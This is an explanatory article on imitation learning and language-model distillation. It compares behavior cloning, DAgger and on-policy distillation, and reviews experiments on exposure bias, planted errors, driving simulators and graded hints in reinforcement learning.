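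The method also works outside games. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes a drone that learned to fly between trees in dense forest from a human pilot's corrections, and flew nearly as well as the pilot. In many of its remaining crashes, the drone dodged a tree and then, once the tree was out of view, hit it sideways while avoiding another. More correction would not have fixed this, because the controller had no memory of what it could no longer see.

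### From steering to writing

Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on a task closer to language, in which a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. The dataset contained about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters. Reading each letter in isolation gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the program's own guesses, reached 85.5%. The gain from DAgger was modest, and the researchers point out that only a small part of the input, the previous letter, depended on the program's earlier output.

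Everything a language model reads after the prompt is its own writing, so exposure bias can take it further off course with each odd choice, much as the kart drifts towards the edge.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, measured this drift in a 4-billion-parameter model that had first trained on a larger model's solutions. They compared its next-token predictions after its own text with those after the teacher's text. The difference grew further into the solution. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, although a difference in predictions is not necessarily an error.

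Chen and colleagues provide evidence about errors. They studied models whose weights they had stored at less than 3 bits each instead of the usual 16, a kind of compression called quantization. This had destroyed the models' ability to solve problems, and the researchers tried to restore it by training each model to match a full-precision teacher on fixed texts. For three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the share of the original performance that came back depended on how much the model had to write:

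| Task | Average length of the original model's answer | Performance restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | No writing needed | 86% |
| School arithmetic problems | About 130 tokens | 56% |
| Short programs | About 130 tokens | 59% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | About 410 tokens | 27% |
| Competition mathematics | About 3,200 tokens | 16% |

Problems with long answers are also harder, so the table alone can't establish that length was the cause, but the answers themselves give stronger evidence. On 200 of the MATH-500 problems, 70% of the smallest model's solutions ended in a loop, repeating the same string of words, compared with 12% of the original's. The compressed model did about as well as the original for the first few dozen tokens and then fell behind. When the researchers then trained it on its own text, loops fell to 17% and accuracy rose from 10.4% to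 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. Quantization disturbs every prediction, so an uncompressed model probably suffers less from exposure bias than these did.

### Scoring the student's own words

Thinking Machines names DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation. Each token's score depends on how likely the teacher would have been to write it at that point in the student's answer, and training makes the student less likely to write tokens that the teacher probably wouldn't have written. Unlike DAgger's expert, the teacher scores the action the student took instead of naming a better one. The student also writes new answers for each round of training, whereas DAgger keeps the data from earlier rounds.

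The quantity that training tries to reduce is the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or reverse KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})\Big]$$

- $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}$ is an average over texts that the student wrote. This makes the method on-policy.
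- $x_{1..t}$ is the text so far, and $x_{t+1}$ is the token the student wrote next.
- $\log\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})$ measures how likely the student was to write that token.
- $\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})$ measures how likely the teacher would have been to write it after exactly the same text.

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher also gives it 0.5, the difference between their log probabilities is zero and nothing needs to change. If the teacher gives it 0.005, the difference is log 100, or 4.6, which is a heavy penalty. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the difference is −0.47, which is a mild encouragement. The average difference over everything the student might write is never negative, and it is zero only when student and teacher agree.

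One example of these scores comes from a question about how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The right answer is none, because they melt, but the student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated the question as arithmetic. Its 235-billion-parameter teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from the earlier tokens.

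Reverse KL averages over the student's choices, while behavior cloning averages over the teacher's, which gives the *forward* KL. The two can favor different students. Suppose a sentence has two good continuations, to each of which the teacher gives 49.95%, and a bad one with 0.1%. A student that always picks the same good continuation has a reverse KL of 0.69, while a student that chooses evenly among all three has 1.67. Forward KL favors the second student, which scores 0.40, because the first gets an infinite penalty for never writing something the teacher often would. Researchers call reverse KL *mode-seeking* because it rewards a student for doing one acceptable thing reliably. That suits a small model that can't learn everything its teacher does.

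*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* finds that reverse KL makes a student's answers less varied and gives unstable training signals where the teacher's predictions have high entropy. Adding forward KL in those places raised the share of mathematics problems that a student solved at least once in eight tries. The gain was 1.4 percentage points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 5.1 for one with 4 billion.

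Reverse KL also can't teach a token that the student never writes, because the teacher scores only the tokens the student wrote. Thinking Machines therefore starts with behavior cloning, so that the student can produce answers like the teacher's, and then switches to training on text the student writes itself. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend this combination in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*. They found that training becomes unstable when student and teacher differ greatly, since one token with a near-zero probability under the teacher can produce an enormous penalty. Plain on-policy distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on three mathematics competitions from 41.3% to 46.8%, and their version reached 49.9%. Their version replaces the penalty where teacher and student disagree strongly and lets the student begin from the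 opening of a teacher's solution, so the improvement over the plain on-policy method came partly from recorded material.

Earlier methods from 2023 and 2024, such as MiniLLM and GKD, already trained students on their own text, but they compared student and teacher over the entire vocabulary at every token. This takes too much memory for long answers, as Xing and colleagues explain, so the newer methods estimate the difference using only the token the student wrote at each position.

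### What it gains over more recordings

In October 2025 Thinking Machines reported a comparison that many later papers cite. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60% on AIME'24, an American high-school mathematics competition, after training on a larger model's answers to 400,000 questions. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. Extrapolating from the first stage, the company estimated that training on recorded answers would have taken about 2 million questions to reach 70%. On-policy distillation used roughly a ninth of the computation this would have required if the answers already existed, and a thirtieth if the larger model had to generate them first.

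The saving is an estimate, since nobody ran the longer training on recordings. The competition has only 30 problems, so ten percentage points amount to three of them. The teachers also differed, with a 32-billion-parameter model writing the recorded answers and an 8-billion-parameter model scoring the student's. Training on recordings can also exceed 70%. The company mentions another Qwen3 model of the same size that reached 86% after training on a stronger model's text, though its developers didn't disclose how many questions that took. The experiment is therefore evidence that on-policy correction takes little compute, and much weaker evidence that it achieves something recordings can't.

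The same report quotes results from the Qwen team, who started with a model that scored 55.0% after training on recorded demonstrations. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Because the model learned from its own text in both cases, the comparison shows the value of scoring every token rather than only the final result, but not whether a model should learn from its own text or someone else's.

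Chen and colleagues (September 2026) did run both kinds of training. They took compressed Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, each at two levels of compression, and made two copies of every one. One copy continued to learn from its teacher's solutions, and the other wrote its own solutions and had the teacher score them. The questions, number of training steps, learning rate and number of samples per step were the same. The copies that wrote their own solutions did better in all 16 comparisons, covering two mathematics tests and two programming tests. These are the percentages of problems solved on one test of each kind:

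| Parameters, bits per weight | MATH-500: start | More recordings | Own text | HumanEval (programming): start | More recordings | Own text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion, 2.79 | 10.0 | 15.6 | 24.2 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| 0.6 billion, 1.88 | 2.6 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 35.4 |
| 1.7 billion, 2.79 | 20.6 | 23.2 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 42.7 | 59.1 |
| 1.7 billion, 1.88 | 8.4 | 15.8 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 32.3 | 45.1 |

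Doubling or tripling the mathematics training on recordings brought almost no further gain, much as extra laps by the expert hadn't improved the kart's driving. The on-policy stage was also short, taking 57 GPU-hours for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 820 for the initial training on recordings. The initial training was still necessary, because the freshly compressed models' own output was too poor to be worth scoring.

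The copies differed in more than whose text they studied. Those that wrote their own solutions also received a reward when the final answer was right or the program passed its tests, and they trained on reverse KL instead of forward KL. Either difference could account for part of their advantage. A cleaner experiment would give both copies the same feedback and vary only the text. The benefit also varied between models. For a compressed 1-billion-parameter model from another family, Falcon3, the on-policy stage at 2.79 bits raised the MATH-500 score only from 16.0% to 19.2% and left programming performance about the same.

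In another experiment, on forgetting, Thinking Machines trained an assistant on the company's internal documents, mixed with recorded chat to preserve the model's existing habits. The assistant's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%, and no mixture of documents and chat prevented such a loss. The researchers then had the original model act as the teacher and score the new model's own chat. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

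Even training a model on its own recorded answers may not be a substitute for correcting its current mistakes. When Thinking Machines trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers it had previously generated, the model became worse at following instructions, although in principle it had nothing to learn from copying itself. According to the company, this is probably because any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behavior. The first update therefore changes the model slightly, and from then on it is training on answers from an earlier version of itself.

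## The case that recorded material is enough

After learning from recordings alone, the kart left its track and the compressed language models fell into loops. Foster and colleagues accept that such failures happen, but argue that they need not get worse as tasks get longer. A learner that copies its expert closely enough will seldom reach a situation the recordings don't cover. Other researchers have tried to include mistakes and their corrections in the recordings, so that a learner that strays can recover.

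### Judging whole attempts instead of single steps

The older analysis behind the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound starts from how often the learner picks a wrong action, while Foster and colleagues start from how often an attempt contains at least one mistake.

Behavior cloning with log loss looks for the policy π that makes this sum smallest over n recordings of T steps each:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}$$

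Here $a_t^i$ is what the expert did in situation $s_t^i$, at step t of recording i. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the product over one recording is the probability that the learner would have made all of the expert's choices. A learner that gives each choice a probability of 0.99 has a 37% chance of agreeing with the expert through all 100 steps. Minimizing the sum over steps therefore finds the policy under which the complete recordings are most likely. Standard results in statistics then guarantee that the learner's complete attempts will increasingly resemble the expert's as n grows.

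To measure the resemblance, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2$$

where τ runs over every possible attempt, and P and Q are the probabilities of that attempt under the learner and the expert. The distance is 0 if the two behave identically and 2 if they never produce the same attempt.

That still leaves covariate shift, because the learner will have to act alone. Imagine the expert driving a lap while the learner sits alongside and names what it would do at each moment. Then they swap seats. Until their first disagreement, both laps pass through the same places, so the chance of a lap without any disagreement is the same whoever drives. A lap without disagreement is as good as the expert's, and any other lap loses at most R, the most reward an attempt can earn. For an expert who always does the same thing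 in the same situation, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{learner's average shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 5%, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R, whether an attempt takes 20 steps or 3,200. (A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so a measure of its complexity takes the place of log|Π|.)

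This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which still holds but can count the same problem twice. If a learner's errors cluster in a few attempts, they spoil far fewer attempts than the bound allows for. If the errors are scattered, each long recording offers many chances to expose them during training, and ε itself falls as the recordings get longer.

### Recoverability and the comparison with DAgger

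DAgger's guarantee depends on the number u, the most that one mistake can cost if the expert then takes over. Foster and colleagues call it the *recoverability* parameter and write it in terms of rewards:

$$\mu=\max_{s,a,t}\Big(Q_t\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big)-Q_t(s,a)\Big)_+$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the reward to expect from taking action a in situation s at step t and leaving the rest to the expert.

With C standing for log|Π| and constant factors left out, the bounds on the shortfall compare as follows:

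| Rewards | Cloning, older analysis | Cloning with log loss | DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A total of 1 for the whole attempt | TC/n | C/n | μTC/n |
| Up to 1 at every step | T²C/n | TC/n | μTC/n |

DAgger has the lower bound only if μ is less than R/T, meaning no single mistake can reduce the total reward by more than an average step contributes.

DAgger might do much better than its upper bound, so Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They construct a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a mistake does little damage (μ = 1). Every method loses at least an amount proportional to T/n on this task, even if it can question the expert throughout. Therefore, no method of correction can beat cloning's bound on every task, although one may still do better on a particular task.

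All this assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates, a condition called *realizability*, and that the learner uses one set of parameters at every step. If it has a separate policy for each step, as in Ross and Bagnell's earlier method, C grows with T and cloning's bound becomes quadratic again. DAgger's bound does not, so correction has an advantage when mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues regard this exception as unimportant in practice, because almost everyone who trains such systems shares parameters across steps.

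The guarantee also weakens if the expert's behavior varies. A teacher model, for example, samples its words, so it may answer the same question in many ways. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. Correction can't remove this difficulty in general either.

Even when the learner could represent the expert, correction works far better than recordings on some tasks. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first move is varied and very complicated, but a simple second move corrects any first move. A learner with only recordings has to master the first move, while one that can ask for help may skip it and learn the second in a handful of attempts. They admit that the example is contrived, but it resembles ordinary teaching, where a pupil may do better to learn a reliable way of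 fixing mistakes than to imitate a virtuoso.

### Longer tasks, same number of recordings

Foster and colleagues tested whether cloning gets worse as tasks get longer. They used Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots at enemies. Each expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Each learner started from random weights but had the same design as its expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert. The researchers varied the length of an attempt from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert always earned about 1.

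For a given number of recordings, the walker's shortfall hardly changed as the task got longer, and the BeamRider player's shrank slightly. So longer tasks didn't need more recordings, but a 500-step recording contains ten times as many examples as a 50-step one, which probably explains the BeamRider player's improvement.

Two other tasks gave less favorable results. A small language model that had to close a string of open brackets in the right order did clearly worse on longer strings, and the performance of a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles fell slightly. Foster and colleagues attribute both declines to the expert's policy becoming more complicated as the task got longer, and the experts' weights grew as this explanation predicts. But the bracket task is the closest of the four to writing. If long texts also require more complicated policies than short ones, a guarantee that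 assumes fixed complexity is of limited use for language models.

The experiments also can't show that correction would have added nothing, because every learner in them used behavior cloning. They don't show that log loss was responsible for the good results either, since squared error did about as well on the two tasks where the researchers managed to train with it.

### A learner that can't copy its expert

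DAgger's early successes don't meet the conditions of this theory. The Super Mario player had no access to the internal game state that its teacher used, and the kart's weighted sum of pixel colors is almost certainly too crude to reproduce a person's steering. When no candidate policy matches the expert, researchers call the problem *misspecified*, and the length of the task matters again.

Suppose a student model has only two possible settings. Setting A copies the teacher perfectly on 999 questions out of 1,000, but on the last one it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of only 1%. Setting B copies every answer perfectly except for one token, which it gives a probability of 5%, so 95% of its answers go wrong. If answers are 100 tokens long, the average log loss per answer is 0.46 for A and 3.0 for B, and training selects A. If answers are 1,000 tokens long, A's loss rises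 to 4.6 while B's stays at 3.0. Training then selects B, which nearly always fails, and more recordings make that selection more certain.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out how bad this can get. They look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2(\text{learner},\text{expert})\;\le\;C_{\text{apx}}\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(\pi,\text{expert})+\text{an error that vanishes as }n\text{ grows}$$

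If $C_{\text{apx}}$ is 1, then with enough data the learner does as well as the best available candidate. With log loss, $C_{\text{apx}}$ grows at least in proportion to T in the worst case. The same is true of any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, so changing the loss doesn't help much. This includes some methods that train on the learner's own situations, such as Ross and Bagnell's scheme with one policy per step, so correcting the learner's own errors doesn't automatically fix misspecification. However, the task used in the proof is extreme, because its best candidate differs from the expert by only $2^{-T}$.

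Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the recordings contain enough information to keep $C_{\text{apx}}$ constant however long the task is. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator does this without access to the expert. It compares candidates in pairs by how likely each makes the complete recordings, and it limits how much any one recording can affect the comparison. In the example above, it would choose setting A, because only one recording in a thousand is evidence against it. But searching through pairs of candidates takes far too much computation for large models. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can remove most of the dependence on length, even for a simplified class of language models.

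A model stored at under 3 bits per weight probably can't represent its full-precision teacher, so misspecification may partly explain why Chen and colleagues' compressed models did worse the more they had to write. The same applies to any small student with a much larger teacher. A larger student might then help as much as a better source of text.

### Better labels for the teacher's text

Another way to reduce exposure bias is to keep the teacher's text and change what the student learns from it. At each token, the student can learn from a *hard label*, the token the teacher wrote, or a *soft label*, the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token. Soft labels contain more information, but *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing them with hard labels works better.

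They measured exposure bias as the student's disagreement with the teacher on the student's own text, minus their disagreement on the teacher's text. Adding hard labels increased disagreement on the teacher's text but reduced exposure bias by a larger amount, so the student matched the teacher more closely on its own text.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that some tokens matter much more than others. A plus sign in place of a minus sign can ruin a calculation, whereas "great" in place of "excellent" usually does no harm. They call places where the exact token matters bridges, and places where several tokens would do gardens. Hard labels push the student to commit to the teacher's choice, which is safest on a bridge, while soft labels preserve the range of acceptable choices in a garden. Their best method adds to the hard-label loss a term meant to make the student more decisive on bridges.

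For a Qwen2.5 student with 3 billion parameters and a teacher with 7 billion, average accuracy on four reasoning tests was 52.5% with hard labels, 51.9% with soft labels and 53.6% with a fixed mixture. The best method reached 55.2%. The fixed mixture improved average performance by 1.43% over on-policy distillation, and each training step took 9.7 times less computation because the student didn't generate any text.

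This small gain in accuracy and large saving weaken the claim that exposure bias requires training on the student's own text. That text can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues applied mixed labels to student-written text, the student did better than one that learned from soft labels on its own text. The choice of labels is separate from the choice of text, so a fair test of either has to hold the other fixed.

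### Learning from planted mistakes

People who write down a solution usually delete their false starts, so ordinary text contains few examples of a mistake followed immediately by its correction. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (August 2024) tested whether adding such examples to a model's original training would help.

The experiments used school-style word problems generated by a program. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio of a school, and the solution works them out one at a time. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small, so the difficulty lies in finding an order that puts each quantity after the ones it depends on. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before those values are known. In the medium set, the models were trained on problems of up to 15 operations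 and tested on problems of 20 to 23. At the time, GPT-4o couldn't solve such problems beyond 10 operations.

The internal states of models trained only on correct solutions often contained some sign of the models' own mistakes. A small classifier reading these states could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, and it detected about 60% of mistakes just after the model made them. But letting the model back up and try again whenever the classifier flagged an error raised accuracy on the hardest medium problems only from 78% to 80%. Even when the model's internal state indicated that a step was wrong, the model often could not find a better one.

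For the main experiment, the program added errors to the training solutions. Before each step, it had a fixed probability of inserting the start of a step that wasn't yet possible, followed by a marker meaning "go back". It could do this several times in a row, so at a probability of 0.5 the solutions averaged one inserted error per correct step. One solution calculates that each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, starts on the film studios' daypacks too early, goes back, and calculates the film studios' messenger backpacks instead.

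All models trained on the same number of tokens. Since planted errors take up space, the models that saw more errors saw fewer problems. These are the percentages they solved:

| Chance of a planted error before each step | 23 operations, question at the end | 23 operations, question at the start | Average over all tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 93.3 |
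| 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 94.9 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 96.2 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 97.5 |
| 0.5, errors masked | 94.8 | 93.2 | 97.7 |

Masking means leaving the planted errors out of the loss, so that they stay in the model's input but the model isn't trained to produce them. It made little difference, because models trained without masking didn't become prone to making errors. With a planted-error rate of 0.2, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. Even at 0.5, a correct step is usually the most likely continuation. If a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, each correct one has a 25% chance and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favors likely text will write a correct one. The models did go back two to four times per problem at the 0.5 rate, though masking reduced this.

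Adding error correction later was much harder. Ye and colleagues took models trained only on correct solutions and fine-tuned them on planted errors with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. With an error rate of 0.2, the average score ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on the size of the addition and on masking. Models with no fine-tuning scored 91.8%, and models that had seen the errors from the start scored 96.2%. Retraining all the weights worked but took as much data as the original training. Correcting errors seems to need a large change to the model, even though a small one is enough to detect them.

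Real solutions don't come with a program that can list every impossible step, so the researchers also tried a method that doesn't need one. They copied the start of a later step from the same solution, inserted it too early and followed it with the marker. Some of these insertions weren't mistakes, since certain steps can come in either order. At a rate of 0.1, the average score was still 95.5%. At 0.5, it fell to 74.6%, far below the score from training on correct solutions alone.

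This is good evidence that corrected-error transcripts can teach more than demonstrations, even when the errors aren't the learner's own. But Ye and colleagues didn't compare these transcripts with on-policy correction. Their problems also suited the method unusually well, because they had one main type of error and the program could produce every instance of it. In December 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that planting errors while fine-tuning ordinary pretrained models mostly failed to teach self-correction.

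### Pushing the car off its path

In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), engineers working on self-driving cars added mistakes to their training data by altering some recorded drives so that the car began away from its recorded path and had to return to it. A model trained without these examples predicted recorded driving more accurately than the full model, but it tended to veer off and was a far worse driver.

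Perturbation matters especially for continuous actions such as steering. In the argument about whole attempts, any disagreement with the expert counts, and a learner that outputs a steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. Its performance then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, a tenth of a millimeter becomes 1.4 meters after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in unstable systems of this kind, no method that learns only from the expert's undisturbed performances can avoid exponential growth of errors in the worst case. It proposes adding noise to the expert's actions during the demonstration, so that the recording includes the expert's response to being off course. The learner doesn't need to be present, and the data remain off-policy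 because the noise, not the learner, determines where the expert ends up.

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) went further and used recorded drives to build simulators in which the learner could practice. One simulator redraws each recorded image as it would look from wherever the learner has steered, which works within about four meters of the original path. The other is a *world model*, a neural network that generates the next camera image from the previous ones and the car's movement. It was trained on 400,000 one-minute clips. Goff and colleagues' company, comma.ai, develops a driver-assistance system called openpilot. Wu and colleagues describe openpilot's training as randomly shifting the camera's position, but in Goff and colleagues' own account the learner's driving determines where the camera goes.

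The correct action comes from a network that is also given the human driver's position a few seconds later. It can plan a route back to that point from wherever the learner is, so nobody has to consult the driver again. But the simulators' redrawn images became more distorted the further the car strayed, so the learner could infer the correction from the distortion instead of from the road. The researchers countered this by limiting how much information about each image reached the part of the network that steers.

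They compared the results with a policy that had simply cloned recorded driving, using a separate simulator for the driving tests:

| Training | Settled into a good lane position | Completed a lane change | Average error on recorded drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Practice in redrawn images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Practice in the world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

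As with *ChauffeurNet*, the policy that best predicted the recordings was the worst driver. Recorded material was enough to train a policy without an expert on hand, but only when the simulators turned it into on-policy correction instead of having the policy just copy it. Both simulator-trained policies later steered real cars. Over about two months, 500 openpilot users had the system engaged for roughly half the distance they drove, while a conventional controller handled the speed.

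## What tutoring and DAgger have in common and where they differ

Wood's tutor and DAgger's expert both teach in situations that the learner's own actions produced. On most other points the two methods differ.

| | Wood's tutor | DAgger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where help lands | On the child's own half-built pyramid | On every situation in the learner's own laps |
| How much help | The least that seems likely to work | The complete correct action, every time |
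| When it comes | During the attempt, after a failure or a request | Usually after the attempt |
| What the learner practices next | A step that builds on earlier success, or the child's own plan | The whole task again |
| How help ends | It drops a level after each success and returns after a failure | The expert's share of control, β, shrinks by a timetable, and the labels stop when training stops |

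DAgger's expert labels even the moments when the learner steered correctly. A child would find this tiresome, but a program retrained only on its mistakes could get worse at what it already did correctly.

DAgger also has nothing like Wood's domain contingency, the choice of what to work on next. Wood thinks a tutor should choose tasks so that every learner succeeds most of the time. With DAgger, a Super Mario player stuck at the first wall learns about that wall but nothing beyond it until it gets past.

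### Fading by timetable or by success

As β decays, the expert acts less often, much as a tutor withdraws help, but it still labels every state visited. If β halves each round, the expert makes about 6% of the moves in round 5, whether the learner by then drives well or still falls off at every bend. A tutor following the shift rule would give more help after a fall.

Tutoring and DAgger also fade help for different reasons. DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's average share of control to approach zero. The shift rule has no such requirement, so a child who kept failing would keep getting demonstrations.

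In theory, a slow handover only delays learning. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) analyzes an extension of DAgger in which the expert's share of control in round i, β, is at most $(1-\alpha)^{i-1}$. The bound on the learner's cost contains a term proportional to $1/(\alpha N)$, where N is the number of rounds. Compared with a full handover after the first round, halving β each round doubles this term, and reducing β by only 10% a round makes it ten times as large. Any benefit of a slow handover, such as freeing Mario from a wall, has to come from the particular task.

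Language models offer a more direct comparison between fading by timetable and fading by success. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, the model begins from the opening of a teacher's solution and writes the rest, much as if the expert drove the first part of a lap. Several methods shorten this opening as training goes on. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ADHint*, instead set its length separately for each question, using the model's current success without help:

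$$w = w_{\max}\,(1-\bar r)+\text{a small random amount}$$

Here w is the fraction of the teacher's solution that the model receives, and $\bar r$ is the share of its unaided attempts that were right. If the maximum w is 80% and the model gets two of eight attempts right, it receives about the first 60% of the solution. If all eight are right, it receives almost none of the solution.

The researchers replaced this success-based rule with a timetable and kept the rest of their method. The model's entropy, a measure of how undecided it is about the next token, fell early in training, then rose sharply as the openings got shorter, and training collapsed. Under the original rule, entropy stabilized. The researchers suspect that the model trained on the timetable had memorized surface features of the openings without learning the reasoning.

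The complete method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six visual reasoning tests to 58.6%, compared with 56.5% for reinforcement learning without hints. Three earlier hint-based methods managed the hints badly and scored between 25.6% and 51.8% on the same tests, lower than training without hints.

### Why leave part of the work to the learner

A tutor who gives partial help finds out what the child can do, and the child practices it. Wood adds that the content of a hint limits what the learner can carry over to other problems. "Find the next biggest blocks" works at every level of the pyramid, whereas pointing to one block solves only the current step. He also warns that tutors can seriously overuse demonstration.

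Another danger is dependence. John Anderson, a pioneer of computer tutoring, warned Wood that pupils who could ask for help whenever they liked might use it to get answers without thinking. Wood expected more pupils to refuse help they needed than to misuse it in this way.

DAgger's learner can't become dependent in this way, because it never sees the expert's label before acting. The label is only a target for later training. The learner also doesn't have to work out the action itself, since training moves the policy towards the label whether or not the learner could have found the action from a hint. A vaguer label, such as "somewhere to the right", would be a worse training target.

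Partial help from a tutor has a counterpart in machine learning, because a language model can read a hint in its prompt and then write its own solution. A model that does this after a one-line hint trains on its own tokens rather than on those of a complete solution it copied, so less help makes the training more nearly on-policy. But the model may learn to solve only questions that come with hints, and it won't have hints when it is used. ADHint reports that this happened when hinted and unhinted attempts were scored together in one group. The hinted attempts kept improving while the unhinted ones collapsed.

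### Graded hints after failure

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes a group of solutions to the same question, often eight, and a program gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each solution then gets a score, called its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

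Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one solution in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, which happens most often on the hardest questions, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, use graded hints to get past this point, and cite the educational literature on scaffolding as their inspiration. Before training, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, reads each problem with its correct solution and writes three kinds of hint. Knowledge hints name a relevant concept or formula, planning hints outline a strategy, and solution hints give concrete steps. Each kind comes in four pieces. Training then goes as follows:

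1. For the first 15% of training, the model gets no hints, because many early failures come from things like an unfamiliar answer format.
2. After that, the model writes eight solutions to each problem. If any is right, ordinary GRPO continues.
3. If all eight are wrong, the program adds the first piece of the knowledge hint to the prompt and the model tries again. After another failure it adds the second piece, and so on.
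4. If all four knowledge pieces fail, the program moves to the planning hint and then to the solution hint, again piece by piece.
5. At the first success, the new solution replaces one of the eight failures, and training proceeds.
6. If all 12 hints fail, the program leaves the problem for another time.

As under Wood's shift rule, help becomes more specific after each failure. But when a problem comes up again, the model first tries it without help, rather than getting help one level less specific after a success. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the hints before training, so they don't depend on what the model got wrong. Scaf-GRPO also has the model start again with a hint, while Wood's tutor works on the half-built pyramid.

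For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, these were the average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Hints during training | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45.2 |
| All three kinds, piece by piece | 50.9 |
| All three kinds, each given whole | 47.7 |
| Solution hints only | 48.4 |
| Knowledge and planning hints only | 48.0 |

Giving hints from the beginning of training eliminated about four-fifths of the gain, which the researchers attribute to dependence on hints. The model needed hints for only 17.4% of its training samples.

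These results favor giving the least help that works, but the evidence is limited. Half of the 5.7-point gain comes from two competition exams of 30 problems each, on which the model solved a total of six more problems. Graded hints beat solution hints by three problems on those exams. The model made one attempt at each problem, so a few lucky answers could change the ranking.

The gain also disappeared in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which reports average scores on six mathematics tests with 16 attempts per problem. Scaf-GRPO scored 21.5% and GRPO without hints 21.9% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and 41.0% and 41.1% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper nonetheless describes Scaf-GRPO as an improvement. The choice of training problems may explain part of the difference from Zhang and Wu's results. Their team deliberately took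 half of its training problems from those the model had failed in all eight attempts, so hints had more opportunity to help.

A related method, from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), did better in the same comparison, with 23.9% and 42.3%. The model writes its own hints from a correct solution, at several strengths, and the method uses them only when the model's unaided attempts give no learning signal.

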